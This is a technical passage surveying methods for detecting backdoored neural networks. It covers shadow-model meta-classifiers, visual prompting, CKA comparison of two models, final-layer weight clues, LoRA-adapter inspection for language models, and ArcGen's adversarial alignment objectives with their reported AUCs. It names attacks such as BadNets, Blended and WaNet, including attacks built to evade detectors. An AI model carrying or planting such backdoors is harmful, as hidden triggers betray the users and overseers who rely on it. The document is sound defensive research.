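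Huang and colleagues call the signature agnostic to architecture, and Kolouri and colleagues say the same of ULPs. This is true in that anyone can compute these features without knowing the network's design, but the features may still differ between designs. Outputs depend most on architecture when the input is unlike the training data, as a black image with one bright pixel is. The final classifier also learns from shadow models, as MNTD's does, so it learns what a clean signature looks like only for those models' architectures.

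The method is also expensive to run. With 256 brightness values, a 28×28 image requires 200,704 queries, compared with ten for MNTD.

#### Fitting a prompt to each model

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, go further and fit the queries to each model under inspection. Their detector, BProm, uses visual prompting, a way to make a finished classifier do a new task without changing its weights. Take a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a picture from STL-10, another set of photographs. The defender shrinks the picture, surrounds it with a border of adjustable pixels $\theta$, and tunes the border until the classifier labels STL-10 pictures as accurately as possible:

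$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f(V(x;\theta)),\, y\big)$$

where $V(x;\theta)$ is the picture with its border. The same border goes around every picture, but each model gets its own.

A backdoor should make this adaptation harder. The network must assign any image containing the trigger to the target class, so training stretches that class's region until it borders all the others. The classes of a clean dataset then fit the distorted network less well. In an experiment with the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy on STL-10 fell from 53% to 48% and then 40% as the poisoned share of the training data rose from 5% to 10% and then 20%.

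The defender trains ten clean and ten backdoored shadow models, fits a border to each, and records their output probabilities on a set of bordered pictures. A random forest learns to separate the two groups using these probabilities, so the verdict doesn't depend on accuracy alone. For the target model, the defender finds the border with a gradient-free search, so black-box access is enough.

Fitting a border to each model could reduce the influence of architecture, because every network then does the same task as well as it can. But some architectures may be easier to prompt this way than others, and architecture would then still confound detection.

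Huang and colleagues tested this by training on ResNet18 shadow models and inspecting MobileNetV2 targets. BProm's AUC was 1.000 against WaNet and against two attacks designed to evade detection. MNTD scored 0.83 on MobileNetV2 against WaNet in Yang and colleagues' GTSRB test, although the two experiments differ in many other ways. BProm's result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of architectures, both convolutional, and only one direction of transfer between them.

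Other results raise doubts about what BProm measures, because its AUC doesn't always match how well an attack works. One of the evasive attacks, using a 4×4 trigger on CIFAR-10, succeeded only 1.6% of the time, yet BProm's AUC was 1.000. The Blended attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with 5% of the training data poisoned, but the AUC was only 0.61. One explanation is that BProm responds to the amount of mislabelled training data, since the AUC for Blended rose to 0.93 at 10% poisoning and 1.000 at 20%. However, this doesn't explain why the AUC was also 1.000 against BadNets with only 0.2% of the data poisoned.

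BProm takes less compute to prepare than MNTD. Preparing twenty ResNet18 shadow models took 4.8 hours on one graphics card, and twenty MobileNetV2 models took 2.4 hours. Inspection is slower, because each target needs its own search for a border. BProm also has trouble with all-to-all backdoors, in which the trigger sends each class to a different target class rather than sending them all to one.

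### Comparing two models for the same task

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025; not the MM-BD group) considers a customer who pays two independent providers to train a model for the same task. If one provider plants a backdoor and the other doesn't, the two models should differ most on images that contain the trigger. The customer can therefore search for a patch that makes them differ.

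This requires a way to compare the insides of two networks whose layers may have different sizes. Suppose the customer runs $n$ images through both and records the activations (the numbers a layer produces) in matrices $A_1$, with $n$ rows and $p_1$ columns, and $A_2$, with $n$ rows and $p_2$ columns. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ differ, the customer can't subtract one matrix from the other. Instead they compute, for each network,

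$$K = H A A^{\top} H, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

Each entry of $K$ records how alike two of the images look to the network, after $H$ subtracts the average activation. $K$ always has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, whatever the architecture. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) then compares the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1 K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\, \|K_2\|_F}$$

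The similarity score equals 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. If one network's activations all double, every entry in its table is four times as large, and the factor cancels. Rotating the activations doesn't change the table.

Wang and colleagues call CKA architecture independent for this reason, but that claim is too strong. CKA removes differences in the size, orientation and scale of a layer, but two architectures may also differ in which images they represent as similar, and this lowers CKA even if both networks are clean. Wang and colleagues measured CKA on ResNet-18 and, at the deepest layer they compared, found 0.87 for clean models and 0.43 for backdoored ones. CKA between a clean ResNet-18 and a clean vision transformer might already be well below 0.87, which would make the effect of a backdoor harder to detect.

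The customer uses about 1,000 clean images to search for a small patch that lowers the CKA between the models and strongly changes their outputs. Some patches can fool a clean network too, so the customer then trains both models a little further on 10% of the clean data, which tends to weaken a planted backdoor. If the patch's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the customer flags the model. In a comparison on six models, adding this second step reduced false alarms from between 10% and 30% to zero without lowering the detection rate.

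Lie Detector found every backdoored ResNet-18 and VGG16 in the architecture comparison. It found 90% to 100% of backdoored CLIP and CoCoOp models, which match images with text, and 80% to 90% of backdoored LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 models, which answer questions about images. The preprint's text describes all these results as 100%, but its table contradicts this. In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues claim accuracy gains over earlier methods of 4.4%, 1.7% and 10.6% for three types of training, compared with 5.4%, 1.6% and 11.9% in the preprint.

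These experiments show that the method can work on several architectures, one at a time. Wang and colleagues give no result for a pair of models with different architectures, which is the case that would matter most here.

Lie Detector also doesn't suit the buyer of an online service, because it requires access to the models' activations and gradients, permission to train them further, and payment for two models. In Wang and colleagues' scenario, the customer specifies the architecture, and so could train shadow models of that architecture instead. The method could also have trouble if both providers train on the same poisoned images from the web, because both models may then be backdoored and respond to the trigger in the same way.

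### With access to the weights

A defender who can read a model's weights has more options than a buyer with black-box access. One is trigger inversion, which examines each model separately. Neural Cleanse, the best-known version, searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign clean images to each class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the network may have a backdoor. Like MM-BD, Neural Cleanse compares classes within one network and needs no pool of shadow models.

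The search is slow, however. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, ran Neural Cleanse on a large benchmark. It took about four minutes per model on MNIST, and searching every class would have taken more than a day for each 200-class model. It found all the backdoored models on MNIST but only 53% to 70% of those on the three other datasets.

Yu and colleagues' detector, DFBScanner, reads only the network's final layer and takes about a millisecond. That layer computes a score $w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i$ for each class $i$, where $h(x)$ is the output of the layers before it. To make the target class score highest whenever the trigger is present, training can increase the target's weights $w_t$, its bias $b_t$, or both. Yu and colleagues found that the architecture, as well as the attack, affects which of these increase. For instance, in a ResNet18 with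 a Blended backdoor, the target class had the largest bias but no unusual increase in its weights.

An earlier detector, DQ, uses only the average weight of each class. The table shows how many backdoored CIFAR-10 networks each detector found in a test with varied patch triggers.

| Architecture | DQ | DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| ResNet18 | 31 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
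| EfficientNet-B3 | 19 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Six-layer CNN | 1 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| PreActResNet18 | 0 of 32 | 31 of 32 |

A clue that works well on one architecture can be useless on a close variant. DQ found nearly every backdoored ResNet18 but none of the backdoored PreActResNet18s.

DFBScanner does better because it chooses from 62 such clues. Its most accurate version chooses clues and sets a threshold separately for each combination of architecture and dataset. On the full benchmark, it detected 97.2% of 4,320 backdoored models and raised false alarms on 4.2% of 382 clean ones. (The false-alarm rate of 0.95% in the paper's abstract comes from a subset with 210 clean models.) But Yu and colleagues configured it with 160 clean and 864 backdoored models that covered every architecture in the test, so these results don't show how well it would work on an unseen architecture.

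DFBScanner can also be used without a preset threshold or clean reference, by looking for outliers in a collection of mostly clean models. When three backdoored models from each of six architectures were mixed into the clean CIFAR-10 models, it found 17 of the 18 with no false alarms. This approach needs many models to compare, so a site that hosts them could use it but a buyer with a single model couldn't.

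Z-PEFT inspects adapters, small sets of weights that people share and add to a language model to adapt it to a new task. An adapter changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W = BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For each attention head in each layer, Z-PEFT computes the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of this change, which measure how strongly the change acts in each main direction. Z-PEFT summarises them with numbers such as $\sigma_1/\sum_i \sigma_i$, the share of the strongest direction, and a linear classifier turns these numbers into a score.

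Pitzalis and colleagues report AUCs of at least 0.99 for adapters to each of five language models, but the training data included the same kinds of adapter as the test data. They don't report training on some base models and testing on another. That would be difficult because Z-PEFT lists its features by layer and head, and models can have different numbers of each.

The Z-PEFT study held out whole adapter methods, which is its nearest equivalent to testing on an unseen architecture. When Z-PEFT was trained on four methods and tested on the fifth, the AUC was at least 0.99 for LoRA, LoRA+, DoRA and QLoRA, but 0.26 for AdaLoRA, which divides its capacity unevenly between parts of the network. With AdaLoRA in the training data, the AUC was 1.00, so these adapters are not inherently hard to inspect.

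The backdoor's contribution, $w\cdot v_a$ in the notation of the first section, must have changed sign in AdaLoRA, so that the features that indicate a backdoored adapter in the other four methods indicate a clean one here. An offset shared by all AdaLoRA adapters can't explain the low score, because Z-PEFT's classifier is linear.

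## How do training objectives remove the architecture signal?

MNTD's training objective rewards queries that separate backdoored models from benign ones, but it doesn't penalise queries whose outputs also reveal the architecture. In ArcGen, Yang and colleagues add such a penalty. They insert a small trainable network, the alignment layers, between a model's outputs and the detector, and train it to produce features from which the detector can recognise a backdoor but another classifier can't recognise the architecture.

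The defender still needs shadow models of several architectures, but only black-box access to the target.

### One model's path through ArcGen

A backdoored ResNet18 that the defender has trained on CIFAR-10 returns 100 probabilities for ten queries, and MNTD would pass these probabilities directly to its detector.

In ArcGen, the 100 numbers first go through the alignment layers. One layer expands them to 400 and the next reduces them to 100 again. Each layer computes weighted sums of all its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. During training, dropout also sets a random half of the values to zero at each step. The 100 outputs are the aligned features.

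Two classifiers take these features as input. The detector has 20 hidden units and returns one score. The architecture discriminator has 512 hidden units and returns a probability for each of the three seen architectures. The defender discards the discriminator after training, so a target model passes only through the alignment layers and the detector. This takes hardly longer than MNTD.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{R}_i(X)$ for the outputs of shadow model $i$ on the queries $X$, as before,

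$$e_i = h(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\phi), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{META}(e_i;\theta), \qquad d_i = D(e_i;\psi)$$

Here $h$ stands for the alignment layers, $e_i$ for the aligned features, $s_i$ for the detector's score and $d_i$ for the discriminator's probabilities. Training adjusts the queries $X$ and the parameters $\phi$, $\theta$ and $\psi$.

The alignment layers have about 80,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 and, with ten queries, about 1.5 million on GTSRB, but the defender trains them on only 1,536 shadow models. They could therefore memorise individual shadow models, and dropout is one guard against that.

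### What the alignment layers add

Suppose a model's outputs were just two numbers. Simple CNNs return (0.2, 0.1) if they are benign and (0.2, 0.4) if they are backdoored, while ResNets return (0.7, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.4). The first number depends only on the architecture, and the second only on whether the model is backdoored. An alignment layer that multiplies the first number by zero therefore removes the architecture signal and keeps the backdoor signal.

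Without alignment layers, the discriminator receives both numbers, and the defender can only adjust the queries. To hide the architecture, the defender must find queries for which Simple CNNs and ResNets return the same first number. This is hard because the networks are frozen, every change to a query alters all their outputs, and the queries must also keep the second number informative. Extra layers inside the detector wouldn't help, since the discriminator would still receive the raw outputs.

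The simplified model from the first section shows what this can achieve and where it might stop. If the outputs are $u_a + b\,v_a + \varepsilon$ and the alignment layers just multiply them by a matrix $W$, the features are

$$e = W u_a + b\,W v_a + W\varepsilon$$

Benign models of all seen architectures have the same average features only if $W$ maps the differences between their typical outputs $u_a$ to zero. Three architectures differ along at most two of the 100 dimensions, so $W$ can remove these differences while losing little other information. The backdoor's effect on the features, $W v_a$, remains unless $v_a$ lies entirely within those two dimensions.

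A fourth architecture may differ from the three training architectures in a direction that $W$ was not trained to remove. The training objective does not stop that difference from reaching the detector. Real alignment layers are nonlinear and can do more than a matrix, but they have the same problem. ArcGen therefore depends on new architectures differing from the training architectures in roughly the ways those differ from each other.

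Yang and colleagues cite the universal approximation theorem in support of the alignment layers. According to the theorem, a large enough network can approximate any function in a very broad class. It doesn't establish that any function removes the architecture signal and keeps the backdoor signal, or that training on three architectures would find one. The paper's subsection "Theoretical Justification of the Alignment Layer" contains no text.

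### The detection loss and the architecture loss

The detection loss is MNTD's objective, averaged over the $n$ shadow models and computed from aligned features instead of raw outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_t\big(s_i,\, b_i\big)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss for one model and $b_i$ is its label, as before.

The discriminator has its own loss, the cross-entropy. If $d_{i,a_i}$ is the probability it gives to the true architecture $a_i$ of model $i$, then

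$$\mathcal{L}_{ad} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln d_{i,a_i}$$

With three architectures, a discriminator that gives the true one a probability of 0.7 has a loss of $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$. If it gives each architecture a probability of one third, its loss is $\ln 3 = 1.099$.

The distribution-level alignment loss is the negative of the discriminator's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{dla} = -\mathcal{L}_{ad}$. Training updates the queries and alignment layers to lower $\mathcal{L}_t + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{dla}$, where $\lambda$ weights the architecture term. This rewards features that help detect backdoors and that raise the discriminator's loss. Meanwhile, training updates the discriminator to lower $\mathcal{L}_{ad}$, so it continues to learn from whatever architecture information remains.

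### Gradient reversal

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the technique for training both sides at once. Ganin and Lempitsky wanted to train an image classifier on one kind of data, or domain, such as computer-generated road signs, and use it on another, such as photographs. In ArcGen, each architecture is a domain and each network is one example.

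Ganin and Lempitsky attached a domain classifier to the features and looked for a saddle point. The domain classifier should have the lowest possible loss given the features, while the features should make that loss as high as possible and still support the main task. Standard software for training networks only lowers losses. Their solution was a gradient reversal layer $R$ between the features and the domain classifier, which they define by two incompatible equations:

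$$R(x) = x, \qquad \frac{dR}{dx} = -\lambda I$$

The layer passes the features on unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass. The domain classifier sits after the layer, so it receives the ordinary gradient and improves. In the same backward pass, everything before the layer receives the reversed gradient and changes in the direction that makes the domain classifier worse.

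Gradient reversal raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on 100,000 synthetic traffic signs from 74.0% to 88.7% on the real signs in GTSRB. Training on real signs gave 99.9%. Gradient reversal did not help a classifier trained on MNIST digits to read photographed house numbers.

In these experiments, training also used unlabelled pictures from the new domain, which makes it domain adaptation. ArcGen can't train on examples from unseen architectures, so its task is domain generalisation. Ganin and Lempitsky's theoretical argument covers only adaptation. It starts from a known bound: the error on the new domain is at most the error on the old one, plus half a measure of the distance between the two domains' features, plus a constant. Gradient reversal shrinks that distance, which is related to the domain classifier's performance. ArcGen's discriminator can only measure distances between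 seen architectures, so the bound doesn't limit the error on an unseen one.

#### ArcGen's updates

With learning rate $\eta$, the updates are

$$X \leftarrow X - \eta\,\nabla_X\big(\mathcal{L}_t + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{dla}\big)$$

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi\big(\mathcal{L}_t + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{dla}\big)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_t$$

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\lambda\,\nabla_\psi\mathcal{L}_{ad}$$

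The last line of the equation improves the discriminator, but the paper's pseudocode has $\mathcal{L}_{dla}$ in that line instead of $\mathcal{L}_{ad}$. Since $\mathcal{L}_{dla} = -\mathcal{L}_{ad}$, a small step by the pseudocode makes the discriminator worse by lowering the probability it gives the true architecture. Updates to both the discriminator and the alignment layers would then raise the discriminator's loss. This could happen without removing any architecture information, because a discriminator that is always wrong also has a high loss.

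This is almost certainly a misprint. Yang and colleagues write that the discriminator has the opposite objective from the alignment layers, and a gradient reversal layer automatically produces the sign in the equation.

The equation also multiplies the discriminator's step by $\lambda$, while Ganin and Lempitsky's original method applies $\lambda$ only to the reversed gradient. ArcGen's version matches the later *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), where the reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and $\lambda$ weights the whole domain loss. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which makes the two versions identical.

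They keep $\lambda$ fixed, however. Ganin and Lempitsky raised it gradually, because an untrained domain classifier gives a noisy signal. If $p$ is the completed fraction of training, they used

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1$$

which is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. ArcGen's listed settings include no such warm-up.

### Why a higher discriminator loss can mislead

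The discriminator's loss is 1.099 for a uniform guess, but 4.605 for a confident wrong guess that gives the true architecture a probability of 0.01. Raising the loss therefore doesn't necessarily make the architectures indistinguishable.

Suppose the features of ResNet18s and SENet18s swap places. The current discriminator misclassifies each architecture as the other and its loss jumps, but a retrained one would separate them as easily as before. During training, the discriminator would learn the new arrangement over the next few steps, the features could swap again, and this cycle might keep repeating.

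In theory, the problem disappears if the discriminator is always the best possible one for the current features. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, prove this for any number of domains. For $C$ architectures with equal numbers of models, their result gives the best discriminator's loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{ad}^{*} = \ln C - \mathrm{JSD}$$

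JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the architectures' feature distributions are from their average. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the distributions are the same. With three architectures, the best discriminator's loss therefore can't exceed 1.099, and it reaches that value only when the features contain no architecture information. ArcGen updates the discriminator one step at a time alongside everything else, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a high loss during training means the information is gone.

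Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, identify another weakness, which is that the loss depends only on the probability of the true class and not on how the rest is divided among the other classes. They compare a uniform guess with the guess (0.33, 0.17, 0.50), where the first class is the true one. The losses are almost equal, but the uneven guess shows that the features still carry information. Roy and Boddeti propose training the features to maximise the entropy of the discriminator's guess, which is highest when the guess is uniform.

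Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, had already used a similar objective, which they call domain confusion. For $C$ domains, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{conf} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{a=1}^{C}\ln d_a$$

and training lowers it for the features. The table compares the three objectives for a single model and three architectures, with the true architecture's probability listed first.

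| Discriminator's guess | ArcGen: raise this loss | Tzeng and colleagues: lower this loss | Roy and Boddeti: raise this entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.357 | 1.384 | 0.819 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) | 1.109 | 1.191 | 1.014 |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 4.605 | 3.077 | 0.112 |

ArcGen's objective is best satisfied by the last guess, and the other two objectives by the uniform one. The objectives also differ in the size of their gradients. The gradient of ArcGen's loss with respect to the discriminator's raw score for the true architecture has size $1-d$, where $d$ is the probability the discriminator gives that architecture. This is 0.3 when $d$ is 0.7, about 0.67 for a uniform guess, and 0.99 when $d$ is 0.01. The training signal to the features is therefore weakest when the discriminator is confidently right, and it keeps growing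 as $d$ falls below its value for a uniform guess. With domain confusion, the corresponding gradient shrinks to zero at the uniform guess.

Roy and Boddeti report that the entropy version beat all their baselines on most tasks, including removing lighting information from photographs of faces. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) also pushes a classifier's predictions towards a uniform distribution, to keep private attributes out of image features. Replacing ArcGen's loss with either objective would take a few lines of code, but Yang and colleagues don't try it.

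### Matching models with the same trigger

The distribution-level loss compares populations of models, while the sample-level alignment loss compares individual backdoored models that share a trigger and target class but have different architectures.

The defender has to plan for this when training the shadow models. Yang and colleagues draw triggers at random, as MNTD does, then use the same settings on each seen architecture. With 256 backdoored models for each of three architectures, this should give 256 groups of three. If $\mathcal{T}_g$ is group $g$, $n_g$ its size and $w$ the number of groups, the loss is

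$$\mathcal{L}_{sla} = \sum_{g=1}^{w} \frac{1}{n_g(n_g-1)} \sum_{\substack{k,l\in \mathcal{T}_g\\ k\neq l}} \left(1 - \frac{e_k\cdot e_l}{\|e_k\|\,\|e_l\|}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors. If two models in a group have features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, the dot product is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. If the third model has features (0.8, 0.6), its distances to the first two are 0.2 and 0.04, so the average over the three pairs is about 0.21. Training would turn all three vectors towards one another.

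Cosine distance ignores vector length. If the features (1, 0) became (3, 0), none of these distances would change, but the detector's score probably would. Models with perfectly aligned features can therefore still get different scores, and the sample-level loss does not correct this difference.

Benign models have no trigger settings, so Yang and colleagues don't match them. As a result, in the simplified model, the sample-level loss aligns only the outputs of backdoored models, $u_a + v_a$, and only the discriminator acts on the benign outputs, $u_a$. If benign models of a new architecture land among the aligned backdoored ones, they cause false alarms. A defender could treat all benign models as one group and apply the same loss to them, or train benign models in matched sets that share data and training settings across architectures.

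The loss also has no term that pushes different groups apart, so it would be zero if the features of every model, backdoored or benign, pointed in the same direction. The detection loss has to keep backdoored and benign models distinguishable.

Yang and colleagues apply the sample-level loss only every fifth epoch (an epoch is one pass through all the shadow models), but it still appears to be a substantial part of training. With 1,536 shadow models in batches of 32, five epochs of ordinary training take 240 steps. The sample-level pass takes one step per group, so 256 groups would add 256 steps, with the same learning rate and no weight to reduce their effect. The length of training is unclear because the paper's list of settings gives 90 epochs, while its cost comparison gives 300 epochs and 3.5 hours on GTSRB.

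### Does masking weights imitate a new architecture?

The remaining component is architecture randomisation. During training, Yang and colleagues multiply a shadow model's weights $\theta_m$ by a random mask of zeros and ones:

$$\theta_{m'} = \theta_m \odot \mathrm{mask}$$

Each weight is set to zero with probability $\beta$. The altered network gives somewhat different outputs, so the alignment layers receive more varied outputs than the pool alone provides. The idea comes from domain randomisation, in which researchers randomly vary the training conditions, such as the physics of a robot simulator, so that a system works better in conditions it wasn't trained on.

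Yang and colleagues describe masking as simulating random transformations of the architecture. Setting weights to zero can, in principle, do this. A 3×3 filter whose eight outer weights are zero works as a 1×1 filter. A residual block whose weights are all zero passes its input along the shortcut, so the network is in effect shallower. If each filter keeps its connection to only one input channel, the layer resembles the depthwise convolutions in MobileNetV2.

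But random masks almost never produce such patterns. If $\beta$ were 0.1 (the paper doesn't give its value), the chance that a 3×3 filter loses its eight outer weights and keeps the central one would be $0.1^8 \times 0.9$, or about one in 110 million. This would have to happen throughout a layer to change the architecture usefully. Masks also can't add parts that the network lacks, such as a transformer's attention layers.

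A new architecture such as MobileNetV2 has weights trained for its own layout, while a masked ResNet18 has weights trained for the full network, with some missing. The masked network behaves like a slightly damaged ResNet18. In the simplified model, masking mostly increases the individual variation $\varepsilon$ and does little to supply a new $u_a$ or $v_a$.

Masking individual weights in the shadow models could still help. Noisier training examples make it harder for large alignment layers to memorise the shadow models, and the detector has to rely on traces of the backdoor that survive small changes. Kolouri and colleagues used dropout on their shadow models for much the same purpose, but dropout disables whole units instead of single weights. Masking too many weights can destroy the backdoor, which would make the training label wrong.

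A defender who fully randomised architecture would vary the depth, filter sizes and activation functions and train each network from scratch, as Oh and colleagues did with their 10,000 digit classifiers. The discriminator would then have to predict these attributes instead of choosing among three named designs. This would take more compute than masking, but not necessarily more than ArcGen's pool, since the defender could train many designs once each instead of three designs 512 times.

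### Other ways to make features invariant

#### Alignment within each class

ArcGen's discriminator isn't given labels for which models have backdoors, so it compares the overall distribution of features in each architecture. These distributions can match even when the benign models differ between architectures and the backdoored ones do too. Suppose that benign Simple CNNs have a feature value of 0 and backdoored ones a value of 1, while for ResNets the values are reversed. With equal numbers of all four kinds, half the values in each architecture are 0 and half are 1. The discriminator can't distinguish the architectures better than chance, although the feature has opposite meanings in them. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, reports a similar criticism that methods with a single domain discriminator ignore the separate clusters within each domain.

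For architectures seen in training, the detection loss should prevent a complete reversal like this one. But it only requires benign and backdoored models to fall on the correct sides of a boundary, so benign ResNets might sit right beside the boundary while benign Simple CNNs sit far from it.

Li and colleagues use a separate discriminator for each class. For backdoor detection, one discriminator would predict the architecture of benign models, and the other would predict the architecture of backdoored models. Training the features against both would make benign models' features similar across architectures, and would do the same for backdoored models. This approach would fill the gap that ArcGen's sample-level loss leaves for benign models, and it wouldn't require matched triggers.

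They combine this with a discriminator that sees all classes, because separate ones can overfit when a class has few examples. To stop it from reacting to differences in class proportions, they weight each example by

$$\beta^m(y) = \frac{N^m}{L\,N^m_y}$$

where $N^m$ is the number of examples in domain $m$, $N^m_y$ the number of those in class $y$, and $L$ the number of classes. ArcGen's pool is balanced, so every weight is 1 and the term is the same as ArcGen's existing discriminator loss. If an architecture had 400 benign and 112 backdoored models, the weights would be 0.64 and 2.29. ArcGen has no such correction, which matters if the pool is unbalanced, as a later section explains.

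*Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations* (Li et al., 2018) also aligns features within each class. According to its abstract, this makes features and labels jointly invariant if class proportions are the same in training and testing. *Domain-Symmetric Networks for Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2019) combines alignment by class with a uniform target like that of Tzeng and colleagues. It applies this kind of loss to whole domains and to each class.

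#### Matching means and covariances

Another approach removes the discriminator and compares summary statistics directly. If $\mu_a$ is the average feature vector of architecture $a$ and $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the penalty for a pair of architectures could be

$$\|\mu_a-\mu_{a'}\|^2 + \|\Sigma_a-\Sigma_{a'}\|_F^2$$

Penalizing differences in mean and variance gives a loss with a clear minimum at zero. There is no adversarial classifier to train, so training can't reduce the loss by exploiting an outdated one. But different distributions can have the same mean and variance. A feature that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, as does a standard normal distribution. Ganin and Lempitsky describe matching means alone as a "first-order" approximation to their method.

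Covariances are also hard to estimate. With 430 features, as on GTSRB, each covariance matrix has 92,665 distinct entries, but a batch of 32 shadow models contains only about 11 of each architecture. The defender would have to use larger batches or reduce the number of features first.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions. It uses a similarity function such as $k(e,e') = \exp(-\|e-e'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones:

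$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(a,a) + \overline{k}(a',a') - 2\,\overline{k}(a,a')$$

Each $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity between models drawn from the two architectures in brackets. The MMD is above zero if models are more similar to others of their own architecture than to models of the other architecture. With this choice of $k$, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same, so it would distinguish the two-valued feature from the bell curve. If the width $\sigma$ is much too small or too large, all pairs of models look equally similar and the penalty has little effect. Roy and Boddeti note that an earlier method for fair representations used an MMD penalty to remove unwanted attributes from features.

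#### Penalising dependence on architecture

The last approach treats architecture as a variable and penalises any statistical dependence between it and the features. A common choice is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of $n$ models, let $K_e$ be a centred table of how similar each pair of models is in its features, and $K_a$ a centred table of how similar the pair is in architecture. Then

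$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_e K_a)}{(n-1)^2}$$

The value is large if models with similar architectures also have similar features. CKA, the similarity score in Wang and colleagues' Lie Detector, is a rescaled version of this value.

If feature similarity is a plain dot product, and architecture similarity is 1 for the same design and 0 otherwise, the HSIC is zero exactly when all architectures have the same mean features, so minimizing it has the same goal as matching means. With a feature similarity function like the one used for MMD, the HSIC also detects other kinds of dependence between features and architecture.

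The advantage of HSIC for backdoor detection is that $K_a$ can record how similar two architectures are. ArcGen's discriminator treats ResNet18, SENet18 and a Simple CNN as equally different from one another, although the first two are both residual networks. A defender using HSIC could instead describe each model by its depth, number of parameters and type of layers, which would suit a pool of many random designs with only a few models of each.

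#### What researchers have tried on backdoor detectors

ArcGen tests gradient reversal with a single discriminator, sample-level matching and weight masking. Yang and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' class-by-class method among other adversarial approaches but don't test it. There seem to be no published results on using entropy objectives, moment matching or HSIC penalties to make a backdoor detector ignore architecture. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from image classifiers, where a domain typically contains thousands of pictures, whereas a backdoor detector has a few hundred networks per architecture.

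Comparing these methods would take fairly little compute, because they can all use the same shadow models. If each took as long to train as ArcGen, training five objectives five times each on GTSRB would take about 90 hours.

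## How well do these objectives work, and which part does the work?

ArcGen detects backdoors in architectures missing from the training pool much better than MNTD does, but its scores vary widely. Yang and colleagues report AUCs from 0.57 to 0.97 on these architectures in the main tests. Most of the improvement comes from the two alignment losses. Either loss is nearly enough by itself, but the losses fail without the alignment layers.

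### Scores on unseen architectures

The evaluation used 16,896 models, with 512 shadow models for each of the three seen architectures (128 on ImageNet). Yang and colleagues trained each detector five times and averaged the results. The table gives mean AUCs over the seen and unseen architectures, along with the lowest and highest scores on the unseen ones.

| Dataset | Attack | ArcGen, seen | ArcGen, unseen | ArcGen, unseen range | MNTD, unseen |
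|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | BadNets | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.62–0.94 | 0.53 |
| GTSRB | Blended | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.57–0.97 | 0.60 |
| MNIST | BadNets | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | Blended | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.75–0.88 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.84–0.96 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.76 |
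| ImageNet | Blended | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76–0.96 | 0.78 |

These tests cover 28 combinations of attack, dataset and unseen architecture. ArcGen has a higher AUC than MNTD and ULPs in all 28, and its AUC is 0.18 higher than MNTD's on average.

The improvement of "up to 42.5%" claimed in the paper's abstract comes from MobileNetV2 networks with a Blended backdoor on GTSRB, where ArcGen has an AUC of 0.9705 and MNTD has 0.5455. The 42.5% is the absolute difference in AUC (0.425); the relative increase would be 78%. This is ArcGen's largest lead over MNTD in these tests. The smallest is 0.004, on MNIST ShuffleNetV2 networks with a BadNets backdoor.

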